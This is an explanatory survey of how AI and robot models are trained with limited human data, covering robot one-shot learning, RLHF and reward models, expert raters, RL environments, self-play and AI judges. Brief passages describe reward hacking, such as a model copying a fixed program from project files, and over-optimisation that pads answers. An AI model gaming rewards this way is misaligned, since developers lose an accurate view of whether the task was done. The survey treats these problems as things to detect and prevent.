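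By August 2026 Generalist was reporting results from seconds of data. *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes a model that takes in the last 30 seconds of video and other sensor readings. A person does a task once with a pair of hand-held grippers, which takes 3 to 12 seconds, and an operator inserts the recording into this 30-second input. The robot then attempts the task with no further training. It succeeded 59% of the time on average over ten simple tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet. Ten small training steps on five minutes of data per task, or about 50 demonstrations, raised the success rate to 83%. For some tasks the single demonstration could come from a simulator, although the pretraining had included no simulated data.

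These figures also come from the company itself. Li (2026), in *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展*, notes that the company has not published enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the model. Li also reports that Jim Fan, who leads robotics research at NVIDIA, cautions that whether one demonstration is enough depends on how far the new task is from the pretraining data. Half a million hours of pretraining data from homes, warehouses and factories could easily include many jars, so a demonstration may tell the model which familiar skill to use rather than teach it a new one.

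The same doubt applies to π0.7, though it is a weaker objection to the model's best result. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that the company had recorded laundry folding on a small two-armed robot but never on a pair of heavy industrial arms. The model still folded shirts with the industrial arms, using noticeably different movements. It succeeded 80% of the time, about as often as expert operators steering those arms through the task for the first time. If this holds for other skills, companies won't have to record everything again whenever they change robots.

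In another demonstration, π0.7 had to put a sweet potato into an air fryer. It managed only part of the task from a simple instruction but did much better when a person talked it through the steps. Physical Intelligence found only two of its own recordings with an air fryer, along with some in a public dataset, and described them as quite different from the test. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* points out that in the public data a robot arm opens an air fryer drawer and puts a bottle inside. That is close to the sweet potato task. Where the skill came from matters to a developer trying to predict how much data the next unfamiliar appliance will need.

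### When human video carries over

Much of the hope for cheap robot data rests on video of people. *HumanNet* (2026) found that pretraining on 1,000 hours of first-person video worked about as well as pretraining on 100 hours of robot data. Ten hours of video currently cost less than one hour of teleoperation. However, the comparison measured prediction error, which is an unreliable guide to success on a real robot.

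*Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Physical Intelligence, tested real robots in four situations that appeared only in human video. For example, the robot data covered putting eggs into cartons, but only the human video showed how to sort them by colour. The team collected 14 hours of such video in total.

In Physical Intelligence's *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in VLAs* (2025), adding human video raised success from 32% to 71% at tidying a spice rack and from 25% to 50% at tidying a dresser. Sorting accuracy for eggs rose from 57% to 78%, and the score for clearing a table from 53% to 63%. The paper describes the gain as roughly a doubling, which fits the spice rack and dresser results better than the other two. For table clearing, data from the target robot was still clearly better than human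 video.

The benefit of human video depended on how varied the earlier robot data was. The team repeated the experiment with models whose pretraining covered 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the variety in its robot recordings. Human video gave no benefit at 0% or 25%, and clear gains at 75% and 100%. With little pretraining, the model represented human hands and robot arms as unrelated things, but the two representations began to overlap as pretraining increased.

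GEN-1 seems to contradict this, since its pretraining included no robot data. The recordings may explain the difference. Generalist AI's wearable devices capture movements in a form closer to a robot's than video of bare hands does, and the company had half a million hours of recordings rather than 14. Robot data may be one way to teach a model how human and robot movements correspond, and better recording devices may be another.

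General AI models offer another shortcut. In *Teach and Grow*, Nie, Liu and Wang (2026) connected GPT-6 Astra to a robot's cameras, planners and controllers. The system turns a few demonstrations into reusable written skills without changing any model's parameters. It averaged 99.9% on LIBERO, a standard set of tasks, and 92.4% on a version with altered conditions, but both are simulated. It could also complete some tasks without demonstrations, though not reliably enough to keep what it had done as a skill.

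### How many real trials a test needs

However a policy learned, developers have to run it on a real robot to find out how well it works. Each run, or rollout, either succeeds or fails, so small tests are very imprecise. To tell two policies with success rates p₁ and p₂ apart, a standard formula gives the number of trials needed for each:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

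The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For success rates of 80% and 85%, n is about 900.

| True success rates | Trials per policy | Robot time for both, at one minute per trial |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 95% | about 70 | 2 hours |
| 80% and 90% | about 200 | 7 hours |
| 80% and 85% | about 900 | 30 hours |
| 98% and 99% | about 2,300 | 77 hours |

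Few studies run that many trials. With 30 trials per task, Gu and colleagues could detect large gains but not small ones. GEN-1 folded 86 T-shirts in a row without human help, but a robot that needed help with 3.4% of shirts would still have a one in 20 chance of doing the same.

This is a limit on throughput, so ten robots can finish the 30 hours of trials in three hours. But comparing twenty policies at 900 trials each would take 300 hours of robot time, plus people to reset the scene. Test runs can also become training data. Physical Intelligence labels its runs by quality and speed and uses them, including the poor ones, to train π0.7.

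Simulated tests are much cheaper. *MolmoB0T* includes 1,000 simulated trials for each of its main tasks, which narrows the uncertainty to about three percentage points. Their weakness is that the simulator may favour the wrong policy. Aljalbout and colleagues recommend checking this with the sim-to-real correlation coefficient,

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²],

where xᵢ and yᵢ are the success rates of policy i in simulation and in reality, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages. A value near 1 means that policies which do better in simulation also do better on the robot. A value near 0 means that simulated scores are little help in choosing between them. Developers need real trials of several policies to calculate it, and a good value for one task may not hold for another.

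In *MolmoB0T*, simulation ranked three models in the same order as real tests but greatly exaggerated the gap between the lowest two. π0.5's average success rate was 10% in simulation and 39% in reality, compared with 42% and 47% for the model with its predecessor's design and 64% and 79% for MolmoBot. The simulated and real tasks weren't identical, and π0.5 was probably at a disadvantage in simulation because it had learned from real images. In another experiment, training on more types of object improved simulated scores, but real scores soon stopped rising. A team that relied on the simulator would have gone on adding objects without improving real performance. A version trained only to open doors succeeded in 78% of simulated attempts but only two of nine real ones, some of which suffered from hardware faults.

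Tests on real robots also measure the effects of hardware faults. Aljalbout and colleagues list wear, heat and ageing batteries among the effects that simulators usually omit. Using more robots can't fully make up for this omission, because a company can learn how well a policy works with a two-year-old battery only by waiting for a battery to age or by ageing one artificially.

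## What do human judgements and demonstrations contribute to training?

A pretrained language model only continues text, so developers use example answers and human judgements in post-training to teach it to answer questions well. A small team can usually collect enough judgements in a few weeks. People who can judge advanced work are harder to find, and the judgements go out of date as the model changes.

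### How a preference becomes a score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns such judgements into a training signal. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that OpenAI used to turn its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. First, people write good answers to a set of prompts, and the model learns to imitate these demonstrations. Next, the model produces several answers to each new prompt, and a person ranks them. The developers use the rankings to train a second model, the *reward model*, to score answers to prompts. Finally, the language model answers more prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. People don't have to read the answers in this last step, so a limited number of judgements can guide training on any number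 of new answers.

The reward model learns from pairs of answers. It predicts a person's choice with the formula

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

and r(A) and r(B) are the two scores. Suppose answer A has a score of 1.5 and answer B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)) = 1 / 1.368, or 73%.

Training software compares the prediction with the person's choice. The penalty is −ln P, where P is the probability the reward model gave to that choice. If the person chose A, the penalty is −ln 0.73 = 0.31, and the software raises A's score a little and lowers B's. If the person chose B, the penalty is 1.31, and the software makes the opposite correction, 2.7 times as strongly. Adding 10 to every score would change nothing, because the penalty depends only on the differences between scores.

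### From backflips to InstructGPT

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used this formula to train simulated robots and programs that play Atari video games. They compare the reward model's scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. A gap of 1 in the model's score corresponds to about 174 Elo points. People watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and took three to five seconds on average to choose the better one.

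With 700 judgements per task, the simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the task's true scoring rule. The Atari programs, with 5,500 judgements per game, had more mixed results. The method also worked for tasks with no scoring rule. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 judgements, which took less than an hour to collect. The main advantage of learning from judgements is that people can recognise a good backflip even if they can't write a formula for one or steer a robot through it.

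For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test. The training data included demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and rankings for 33,000. Each ranking covered four to nine answers, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per ranking and roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons in total.

The contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers. They also preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3, which has 175 billion. By this measure, human feedback improved the answers more than a hundredfold increase in size did. Contractors who had supplied no training data had about the same preferences, so InstructGPT hadn't just learned the tastes of the people who trained it.

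### How many hours it takes

If a demonstration takes 15 minutes and a ranking takes five, InstructGPT's demonstrations would take 3,250 hours and its rankings 2,750, for a total of 6,000 hours. Forty people working 40 hours a week would finish them in just under four weeks.

The true figure was higher, at about 20,000 hours according to OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), which is 12 or 13 weeks of work for 40 people. The assumed times may be too short, and the contractors also had to learn the job and rate the finished models. But this is a throughput limit, so 200 people could do the same work in two and a half weeks.

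Meta collected over a million comparisons for its Llama 2 models in 14 weekly batches, according to *Llama 2* (2023). If each comparison took two minutes, a million would take about 33,000 hours, or 14 weeks of full-time work for 60 people.

Developers also gain less and less from additional comparisons. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reward models learned very little from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons and improved steadily after that. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and measured how much each one could improve a language model's answers. The best improvement followed

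gain = a + b × √(log M),

where M is the number of comparisons and a and b are fitted constants. On this curve, the first 10,000 comparisons bring half of the improvement that occurs between 600 and 300,000. Going on to 3 million would add only about 30% of that improvement. In both studies a large reward model supplied the labels in place of people, so the exact numbers may not carry over to human judgements. Still, it seems unlikely that a developer with a few hundred thousand comparisons is held back mainly by a lack of more.

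### Raters who disagree

Adding more raters can't produce agreement where people judge things differently. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, when chance alone would give 50%. Experts do no better on harder material. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was (0.714 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.43 overall, 0.50 for law and 0.35 for the arts.

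The same study treats 71.4% as a practical upper bound on how well a model can predict these judgements, which may be too pessimistic. A model that always picks the more popular answer would match a randomly chosen expert 71% of the time if the experts were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, but 83% of the time if they split in the same proportion on every pair. The study's own model reached 66%.

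Disagreement among annotators does little harm in training. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improved the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In one experiment, three annotators judged each pair of replies. Reward models trained on one randomly chosen label per pair were as accurate as those trained only on pairs where all three annotators agreed.

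Collecting several human judgements per example matters more in testing a reward model than in training it. In one study, training seemed to raise a reward model's accuracy by only about one percentage point, from 59.0% to 60.2%, when measured against single labels. On the pairs with unanimous labels, accuracy rose from 66.8% to 71.0%. A developer can therefore save money by collecting one judgement per training example, but needs several for each test example. The researchers caution that this may not hold for factual work, because they measured how engaging replies were, which depends on taste.

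The choice of raters also affects what the model learns. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that InstructGPT learned the preferences of mostly English-speaking contractors in the United States and Southeast Asia who were following OpenAI's instructions, rather than human values in general.

### When a higher score means a worse answer

A reward model only approximates human judgement, and reinforcement learning finds answers that exploit the model's errors. For example, if raters usually chose the longer answer because it was more complete, a language model may learn to pad its answers. Past some point, the score keeps rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call *over-optimisation*.

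Gao and colleagues measured the effect. Collecting enough human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model as the standard of true quality and trained smaller reward models on its judgements. In one experiment, a language model wrote n answers to each prompt and software kept the one that a small reward model scored highest. The true quality of the chosen answers, R, followed

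R = d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the language model's usual ones, and α and β are fitted constants. Quality rises at first, peaks at d = α / 2β, and is back where it started at twice that distance. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the peak would be at d = 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, but in these experiments it worked no better than stopping training early.

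Meta ran into over-optimisation with real users. The reward model normally scored a successful new version's replies above the old version's in 50% to 65% of comparisons. For version 12 the figure jumped to 70.7%, but in a week-long test, engagement among people who used the characters fell by 2.9%. The new version had won only 43.7% of comparisons on conversations from Meta's internal testers, which was a warning sign. The team now aims for about 60% and treats anything above 65% as suspicious.

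### Why old judgements expire

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) explain in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* why a reward model's scores become less reliable as training continues. People judged answers from an earlier version of the model being trained, which now writes answers unlike any they judged. The usual remedy is to collect judgements on the new answers and retrain the reward model.

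Some tasks need human judgements throughout training, not only at the start. When Christiano and colleagues used only judgements collected at the start, a program playing the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so the rallies went on endlessly. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) collected judgements throughout training, and sometimes had to pause it until people had supplied enough. Collecting them this way mattered for summarising text but not for simpler changes of style.

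Meta's results show how quickly a reward model can become outdated. The table gives the model's accuracy on each new batch of judgements about chat replies, before and after the team added that batch to the training data.

| Batch | Trained on earlier batches only | Trained on this batch too |
|---|---|---|
| 18 October 2024 | 57.2% | 72.1% |
| 18 November 2024 | 55.7% | 72.5% |
| 29 December 2024 | 61.9% | 74.2% |

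A reward model's accuracy fell from 72% on one batch to between 56% and 57% on the next, about a month later. Guessing would give 50%. The changing language model was probably only part of the reason, because Meta was also adding features such as image generation, and people may have been using the characters differently.

The rounds of judging have to happen one after another, because nobody can judge a model's answers before the model exists. More raters can only shorten each round, perhaps to a day. But a developer may not need many rounds. In experiments with small models and simulated raters, Wolf and colleagues found that most methods gained little after the third round, though some over-optimisation remained even after the fourth.

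Each round can also be harder to judge than the last. As Llama 2 improved, annotators far more often rated the two answers about equally good or said they were unsure. When both answers look fine to most people, the developer needs someone who knows the subject well enough to tell which is better. OpenAI acknowledged in 2022 that RLHF assumes people can judge the work accurately, and that this assumption would become less true for tasks such as finding every flaw in a large program.

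### From crowd workers to specialists

Mercor, which supplies professionals to AI developers, describes a shift around 2024 from low-skilled crowd work to teams of software engineers, lawyers, doctors and bankers (Sequoia Capital, *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*). Mercor profits from this shift, but pay rates support its account. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues estimated their labour costs at the US minimum wage, about $7 an hour. Recruiters now offer lawyers $400 an hour, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

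Specialists still compare answers, but each comparison takes much longer. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026), engineers with at least three years' experience compared pairs of plans and programs for testing AI agents. They averaged 68 minutes per case, about a thousand times as long as the people who compared robot clips in 2017. At that speed, InstructGPT's 33,000 rankings would have taken 40 people 23 weeks.

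Specialists also demonstrate whole tasks at a computer. For *AgentHorizon* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, professional annotators designed and recorded 850 tasks without help from AI. This took 3,400 hours, an average of four hours per task, and produced 166 hours of video. The average recording lasts about 12 minutes, so most of the time went into work other than the recorded demonstrations. Checking recordings also takes time. For *OSReward* (2026), three graduate students judged each recording of an AI agent using a computer, and experienced researchers settled disagreements. The judging took about 800 hours.

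A *rubric* is a list of criteria that a good answer to a particular prompt should meet. A specialist writes it once, and software can then apply it to thousands of attempts at that prompt. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) used 7 to 20 criteria per prompt, weighted by importance. In the simplest version, a model checks an answer against each criterion, and the reward is the share of the available points that the answer earns. If three criteria are worth 5, 3 and 1 points, an answer that meets the first and third gets 6 out of 9, or 0.67. Human-written rubrics in medicine and science were scarce, so the team had language models write them from reference answers.

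Rubrics can also show which criteria a model fails to meet, so that training can target them. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), the strongest model met every criterion on only 40.4% of the tasks. A model that met each criterion 95.6% of the time would do about as badly on tasks with 20 independent criteria. The study reports substantial improvements from training on modest amounts of expert-written data.

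Writing rubrics is slow. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (科技迷M, 2026), a Chinese feature on people who train AI, describes a Mercor project in which several hundred people wrote prompts, ideal answers and detailed criteria. Each task took several hours, and then someone else reviewed it.

### Building places to practise

Specialists also help to build RL environments, in which a model learns by trial and error. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the field for Epoch AI in early 2026. An environment might be a copy of a holiday rental website, with tasks such as finding the cheapest two-bedroom flat in a city on given dates. A program checks the answer. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000 to make, and a good copy of a complex product such as the messaging program Slack can cost around $300,000.

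Much of the effort goes into preventing *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. For example, a model that is supposed to fix a program may copy the corrected version from the project's files. Builders have to look for such shortcuts, remove them and test again, often many times.

Tasks also have to be the right difficulty for the model. Reinforcement learning compares successful attempts with failed ones, so a model learns nothing from a task that it always passes or always fails. Some developers want at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts, and may discard a task once the model passes about 70% of the time. Tasks therefore stop being useful as models improve, much as preference judgements do.

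Trajectory Labs builds environments for several leading AI companies. Its chief executive, Peter McIntyre, says in an interview in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* (July 2026) that a shortage of human expertise severely limits this work. The company trains models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. It needs expert red-teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses, to design the tasks, and McIntyre says there are "only so many top red teamers in the world that you can hire". He warns that companies that rush will "just produce slop".

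One founder interviewed by Barber and Denain disagrees, saying that finding experts isn't that hard, but managing them and checking their work is. Both may be right about their own fields, since there are many lawyers and accountants to recruit but far fewer people who are very good at attacking AI systems. Mercor says that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. If each of them worked five hours, they would supply 150,000 hours a week, over seven times what InstructGPT took in total.

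AI companies can use money to draw existing specialists away from other work, but not to produce new ones quickly. Experts with an average of 14 years' experience helped create the tasks in GDPval, an OpenAI test covering 44 occupations, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. A company can hire such experts within weeks if they exist, but someone entering one of these occupations today would need 14 years to gain as much experience.

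## Where has AI feedback or self-play replaced people?

When experts are scarce, a developer can try to train a model without them. In self-play, a program plays against itself and the rules determine the winner. With verifiable rewards, software checks the model's answers to math or coding problems. With AI feedback, another model compares answers in place of a human rater. All three have matched or beaten training on human data in some tasks, but each still uses something people made, such as the rules, the problems, or the text the judging model was trained on.

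### Self-play

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo first learned by predicting the moves of human experts. It then improved through reinforcement learning and beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero (Google DeepMind, 2017), used no human games.

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, explain how it learned. A network takes in a board position and outputs a probability p for each move and an estimate v of who will win. Before each move, a search runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue and produces better move probabilities, π. When the game ends, the rules give the result z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training software then adjusts the network to reduce

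(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

plus a small term that keeps the parameters from growing too large. The first part improves the network's prediction of the winner, and the second moves its choices towards those the search found. A better network then makes the next search stronger.

AlphaGo Zero began with random moves and played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. If a human game takes an hour, two people would need 560 years of continuous play to complete that many. AlphaGo Zero then beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0.

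That score overstates the benefit of leaving out human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design, worth roughly 1,200 Elo points. For a fairer test, the team trained the same network to predict the moves in human games. This version played better at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but the self-play version became the stronger player within 24 hours. However, the human-trained network never practised against itself. AlphaGo Master used much the same method as AlphaGo Zero, but also drew on human games and hand-designed features. It lost 89 to 11 to a larger AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days. Human games seem to have helped early in training without giving a lasting advantage.

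DeepMind applied the same method to chess and shogi in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). In Go, chess and shogi, software can simulate every legal move and determine the winner exactly. Few jobs have such exact rules, and even a game is harder to simulate when the program has to cooperate with a human partner.

### Answers that software can check

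Verifiable rewards extend the idea to problems with a known answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, compares two models that started from the same pretrained model. One of them, R1-Zero, had no example solutions to imitate. It wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program compared each final answer with the known one or ran the code against tests. R1-Zero also received a reward for using the required format.

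The training method compares each answer's reward with those of the other 15:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation.

Suppose four of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1, while the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so A is 1.73 for each correct answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and the others less likely. Over the whole run, software scored about 5.3 million answers. If people had spent one minute scoring each answer, they would have needed 89,000 hours, over four times as long as all the human work on InstructGPT.

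R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, well above the average score of human competitors. But its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To fix this, DeepSeek trained R1 on thousands of example conversations before reinforcement learning. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), these included R1-Zero answers that human annotators had filtered and corrected. Later stages added writing tasks and a reward model for helpfulness.

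| Test | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| CNMO 2024 (mathematics) | 88.1% | 78.8% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0% | 65.9% |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6% | 83.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (conversation) | 24.7% | 87.6% |

The extra training improved conversation a great deal but competition mathematics only a little. Not all of the improvement came from people, because DeepSeek's V3 model, rather than human raters, made the 66,000 comparisons behind the helpfulness reward. An AI judge also scores AlpacaEval. The contribution of the example conversations is clearer in an intermediate version, which scored 71.7% on IF-Eval, up from 46.6%, but its AIME score dropped to 59.0% before later training restored it.

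Some methods also have the model invent the problems. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one model proposes and solves tasks, and a software environment checks the solutions. The model earns rewards for proposing tasks that are difficult but learnable. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) applies self-play to longer tasks in simulated households, science experiments and phone-style apps, without tasks, demonstrations or reward labels from people. People still have to build the environments, which can be expensive. Another method, R-Zero, needs no environment because it accepts whichever answer most of the model's attempts give, so it fails when most attempts make the same mistake.

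Software can also check whole mathematical proofs. If a model writes a proof in the Lean language, a computer can check every step, so nobody has to read the proof to find out whether the reasoning is valid.

### A written set of principles

Most requests to a chatbot have no answer that a program can look up. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic replaced human labels about harm with a model's choices, guided by 16 written principles. Under one principle, the model chooses the response that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give.

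Training began with a model that human feedback had already made helpful. It answered prompts meant to provoke harmful replies, criticised each reply according to a randomly chosen principle, and rewrote it. A pretrained model then learned to imitate the rewritten replies. This model wrote two replies to each prompt, and a judging model estimated the probability that each was the less harmful. Anthropic used these probabilities in place of human raters' choices to train a reward model, and the remaining steps followed ordinary RLHF.

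People still supplied much of the data. The reward model learned from 182,831 AI comparisons about harm, but also from 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, and people had written 42,496 of the prompts. Crowd workers judged the finished model less harmful than one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harm. Part of that gain may come from clearer instructions. Anthropic told these workers to prefer a reply that explained its objection over an evasive one, whereas the people who made the older labels tended to prefer evasive replies. With AI feedback, though, a developer that wants a different kind of reply can rewrite a principle instead of collecting tens of thousands of new labels.

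Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) at Google compared human and AI feedback more directly in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They trained one model on human labels and another on labels from a larger AI model. When human evaluators compared the two models' summaries, they preferred each model's half the time. In a separate test, evaluators rated 88% of the AI-feedback model's replies harmless, compared with 76% for the model trained on human labels. Lee and colleagues estimate that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

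They also tried having an AI judge score every new answer from 1 to 10 during training, with no reward model. Evaluators preferred the result 60% of the time over a version that used a reward model trained on the same judge's labels. An AI judge avoids the delay as well as the cost of another round of human judgements, because it can score new answers as fast as the model writes them. Developers have since extended AI judges to testing models and scoring rubrics, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

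### Where AI judges go wrong

GPT-4 agreed with people's preferences between chatbot answers over 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other, according to *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026). Agreement was lower in a more recent test that covered several languages and criteria.

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve AI judges on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. The judges chose an answer or declared a tie on each of five criteria, such as truthfulness and naturalness. The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched the human label 68.8% of the time. Always giving the most common label for each criterion and language would have scored 66.0%, mainly because people declared so many ties. The judges were all from 2025 or earlier. Only one person labelled each pair, so some of the judges' errors may be ordinary disagreements.

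Adding more AI judges helped less than one might hope, because they tend to make the same mistakes. The majority vote of the five best judges did slightly worse than the best judge alone. Kappa, the measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.46 among those five but only 0.28 between them and people. On 8.9% of the comparisons, all five gave the same verdict and the human annotator disagreed.

Some of the errors are predictable:

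- **Length.** AI judges chose the longer answer 64.9% of the time and people 60.2%. For overall quality, the gap grew to 9.1 points when one answer was at least twice as long as the other.
- **Style.** In *Judging the Judges* (2026), people preferred text with headings and bullet points 57% of the time, while four of five AI judges did so 17 to 40 points more often. The test was small, with 30 pairs and two annotators.
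- **Position.** The judges in *PRIMEAPE* kept the same verdict only 64.8% of the time when the two answers swapped places. The best ones managed about 87%.
- **Their own output.** In nine of twelve tests, a judge favoured answers from its own model family by 5 to 11 points.

*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out that a judge might choose answers from its own model family because they really are better. Mikhailov and colleagues dealt with this by comparing the judges' assessments with people's assessments of the same answers.

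Developers can reduce the simpler biases in AI judges. DeepSeek asked its judge about each pair four times with the answers in random order, and balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected answers across the dataset. Asking a judge to explain its verdict is less useful, because a coherent explanation is poor evidence that the verdict is right. When a judge in *PRIMEAPE* was wrong, its explanation supported the wrong verdict 87% of the time.

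### Mixing a few human labels with many AI ones

Collecting more AI labels doesn't remove their bias. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines bias as any difference between how an AI judge chooses and how people choose. Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer the longer answer, and the true figure is 60.2%. A million labels from the judges in *PRIMEAPE* would give about 64.9%, 4.7 points too high. Five hundred human labels would typically be off by about 2.2 points.

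A small number of human labels can be very useful if they correct AI labels. In 2023, Lee and colleagues saw no gain from combining the two kinds of label, but newer methods do better.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) began with 40 million comparisons from public datasets and kept 26 million. People checked a small part of the data. An AI judge labeled the other comparisons that needed new labels, and software added similar human-checked examples to its prompt each time. In a test of one round, filtering data with the AI judge alone raised the reward model's average score by 0.1 points, while human checking raised it by 2.3. Adding human-checked examples to the judge's prompt scored 0.9 points higher than using the judge alone.

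The human checkers, however, had AI-written guidance, search engines and AI assistants. With this help, their labels added 3.2 points, compared with 0.4 when they saw only the conversation and the two answers. Much of the labels' value seems to come from people and software working together.

Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, let a small trusted dataset decide how much each label should count. They gave every training example a weight wᵢ and trained the reward model to reduce

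L = Σ wᵢℓᵢ,

where ℓᵢ is the penalty for a wrong prediction on example i. Software calculated how a small change in each weight would affect the trained model's error on a few thousand trusted comparisons, then raised the weights that helped and lowered those that did harm. Without weights, 45,000 human labels worked better than 110,000 from the model Gemini 3 Flash, and combining them was no better than using the human labels alone. With weights, the combination beat either source.

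Another approach is to give people only the difficult cases. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a study of fact-checking, an AI rater was right 87.7% of the time and individual people 75.1%. On the cases where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Giving people just those cases produced better results than using only people or only the AI. This saves people time, but the cases they get are harder than average.

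### Training on a model's own output

A model that learns from its own output can gradually lose variety, which researchers call *model collapse*. A simple calculation shows why. Take 100 random values from a bell curve, fit a new bell curve to them, take 100 values from that one, and repeat. If the fit uses the average squared distance from the sample's own mean, each round shrinks the expected variance by 1%. After k rounds with n values each, it is

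V = V₀(1 − 1/n)^k.

With n = 100, only 37% of the variance remains after 100 rounds. Rare values disappear first, because a small sample often misses them and the next curve can't recover them. If half the values in each round come from the original curve instead, the variance stays within about 2% of its starting value.

Language models are far more complicated than bell curves, but the calculation suggests two remedies, which are to keep some original data or to have something other than the model select its output. AlphaGo Zero trained on 29 million of its own games in its longer run and kept improving, because the rules of Go determined the winner of each one. By contrast, Liu and colleagues found that adding 12 million unfiltered public comparisons, many labeled by AI, did not improve their first reward model.

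Developers can't completely avoid training on model output. DeepSeek pretrained the model behind R1 only on web pages and e-books, but found that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

### When a check can replace a person

Software can replace people completely when two conditions hold. Checking an answer has to take less work than finding one, or training would need an expert for every attempt. The check also can't depend on how people react, because a model can only predict their reactions.

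A proof in Lean meets both conditions. People still have to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, but only once, however many proofs the model attempts.

Programs mostly meet these conditions. Tests can run without a person, though they cover only the behaviour somebody thought to test and don't show whether users will find the program convenient. Tests can also be slow. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because each evaluation took too long. Faster computers would shorten this delay, unlike the wait for a laboratory experiment.

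An essay only partly meets the conditions. Software can count the words and check many of the facts, but whether the argument is clear or moving depends on readers. AI feedback did work as well as human feedback on Lee and colleagues' summaries, probably because the judging model had learned what people tend to like from a huge amount of human writing. Its predictions of what people like can be good enough for familiar kinds of text, but developers still need readers to find out where they fail. Such predictions also become less reliable when a model is trained heavily on them. DeepSeek used its preference rewards for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps because longer use led to reward hacking.

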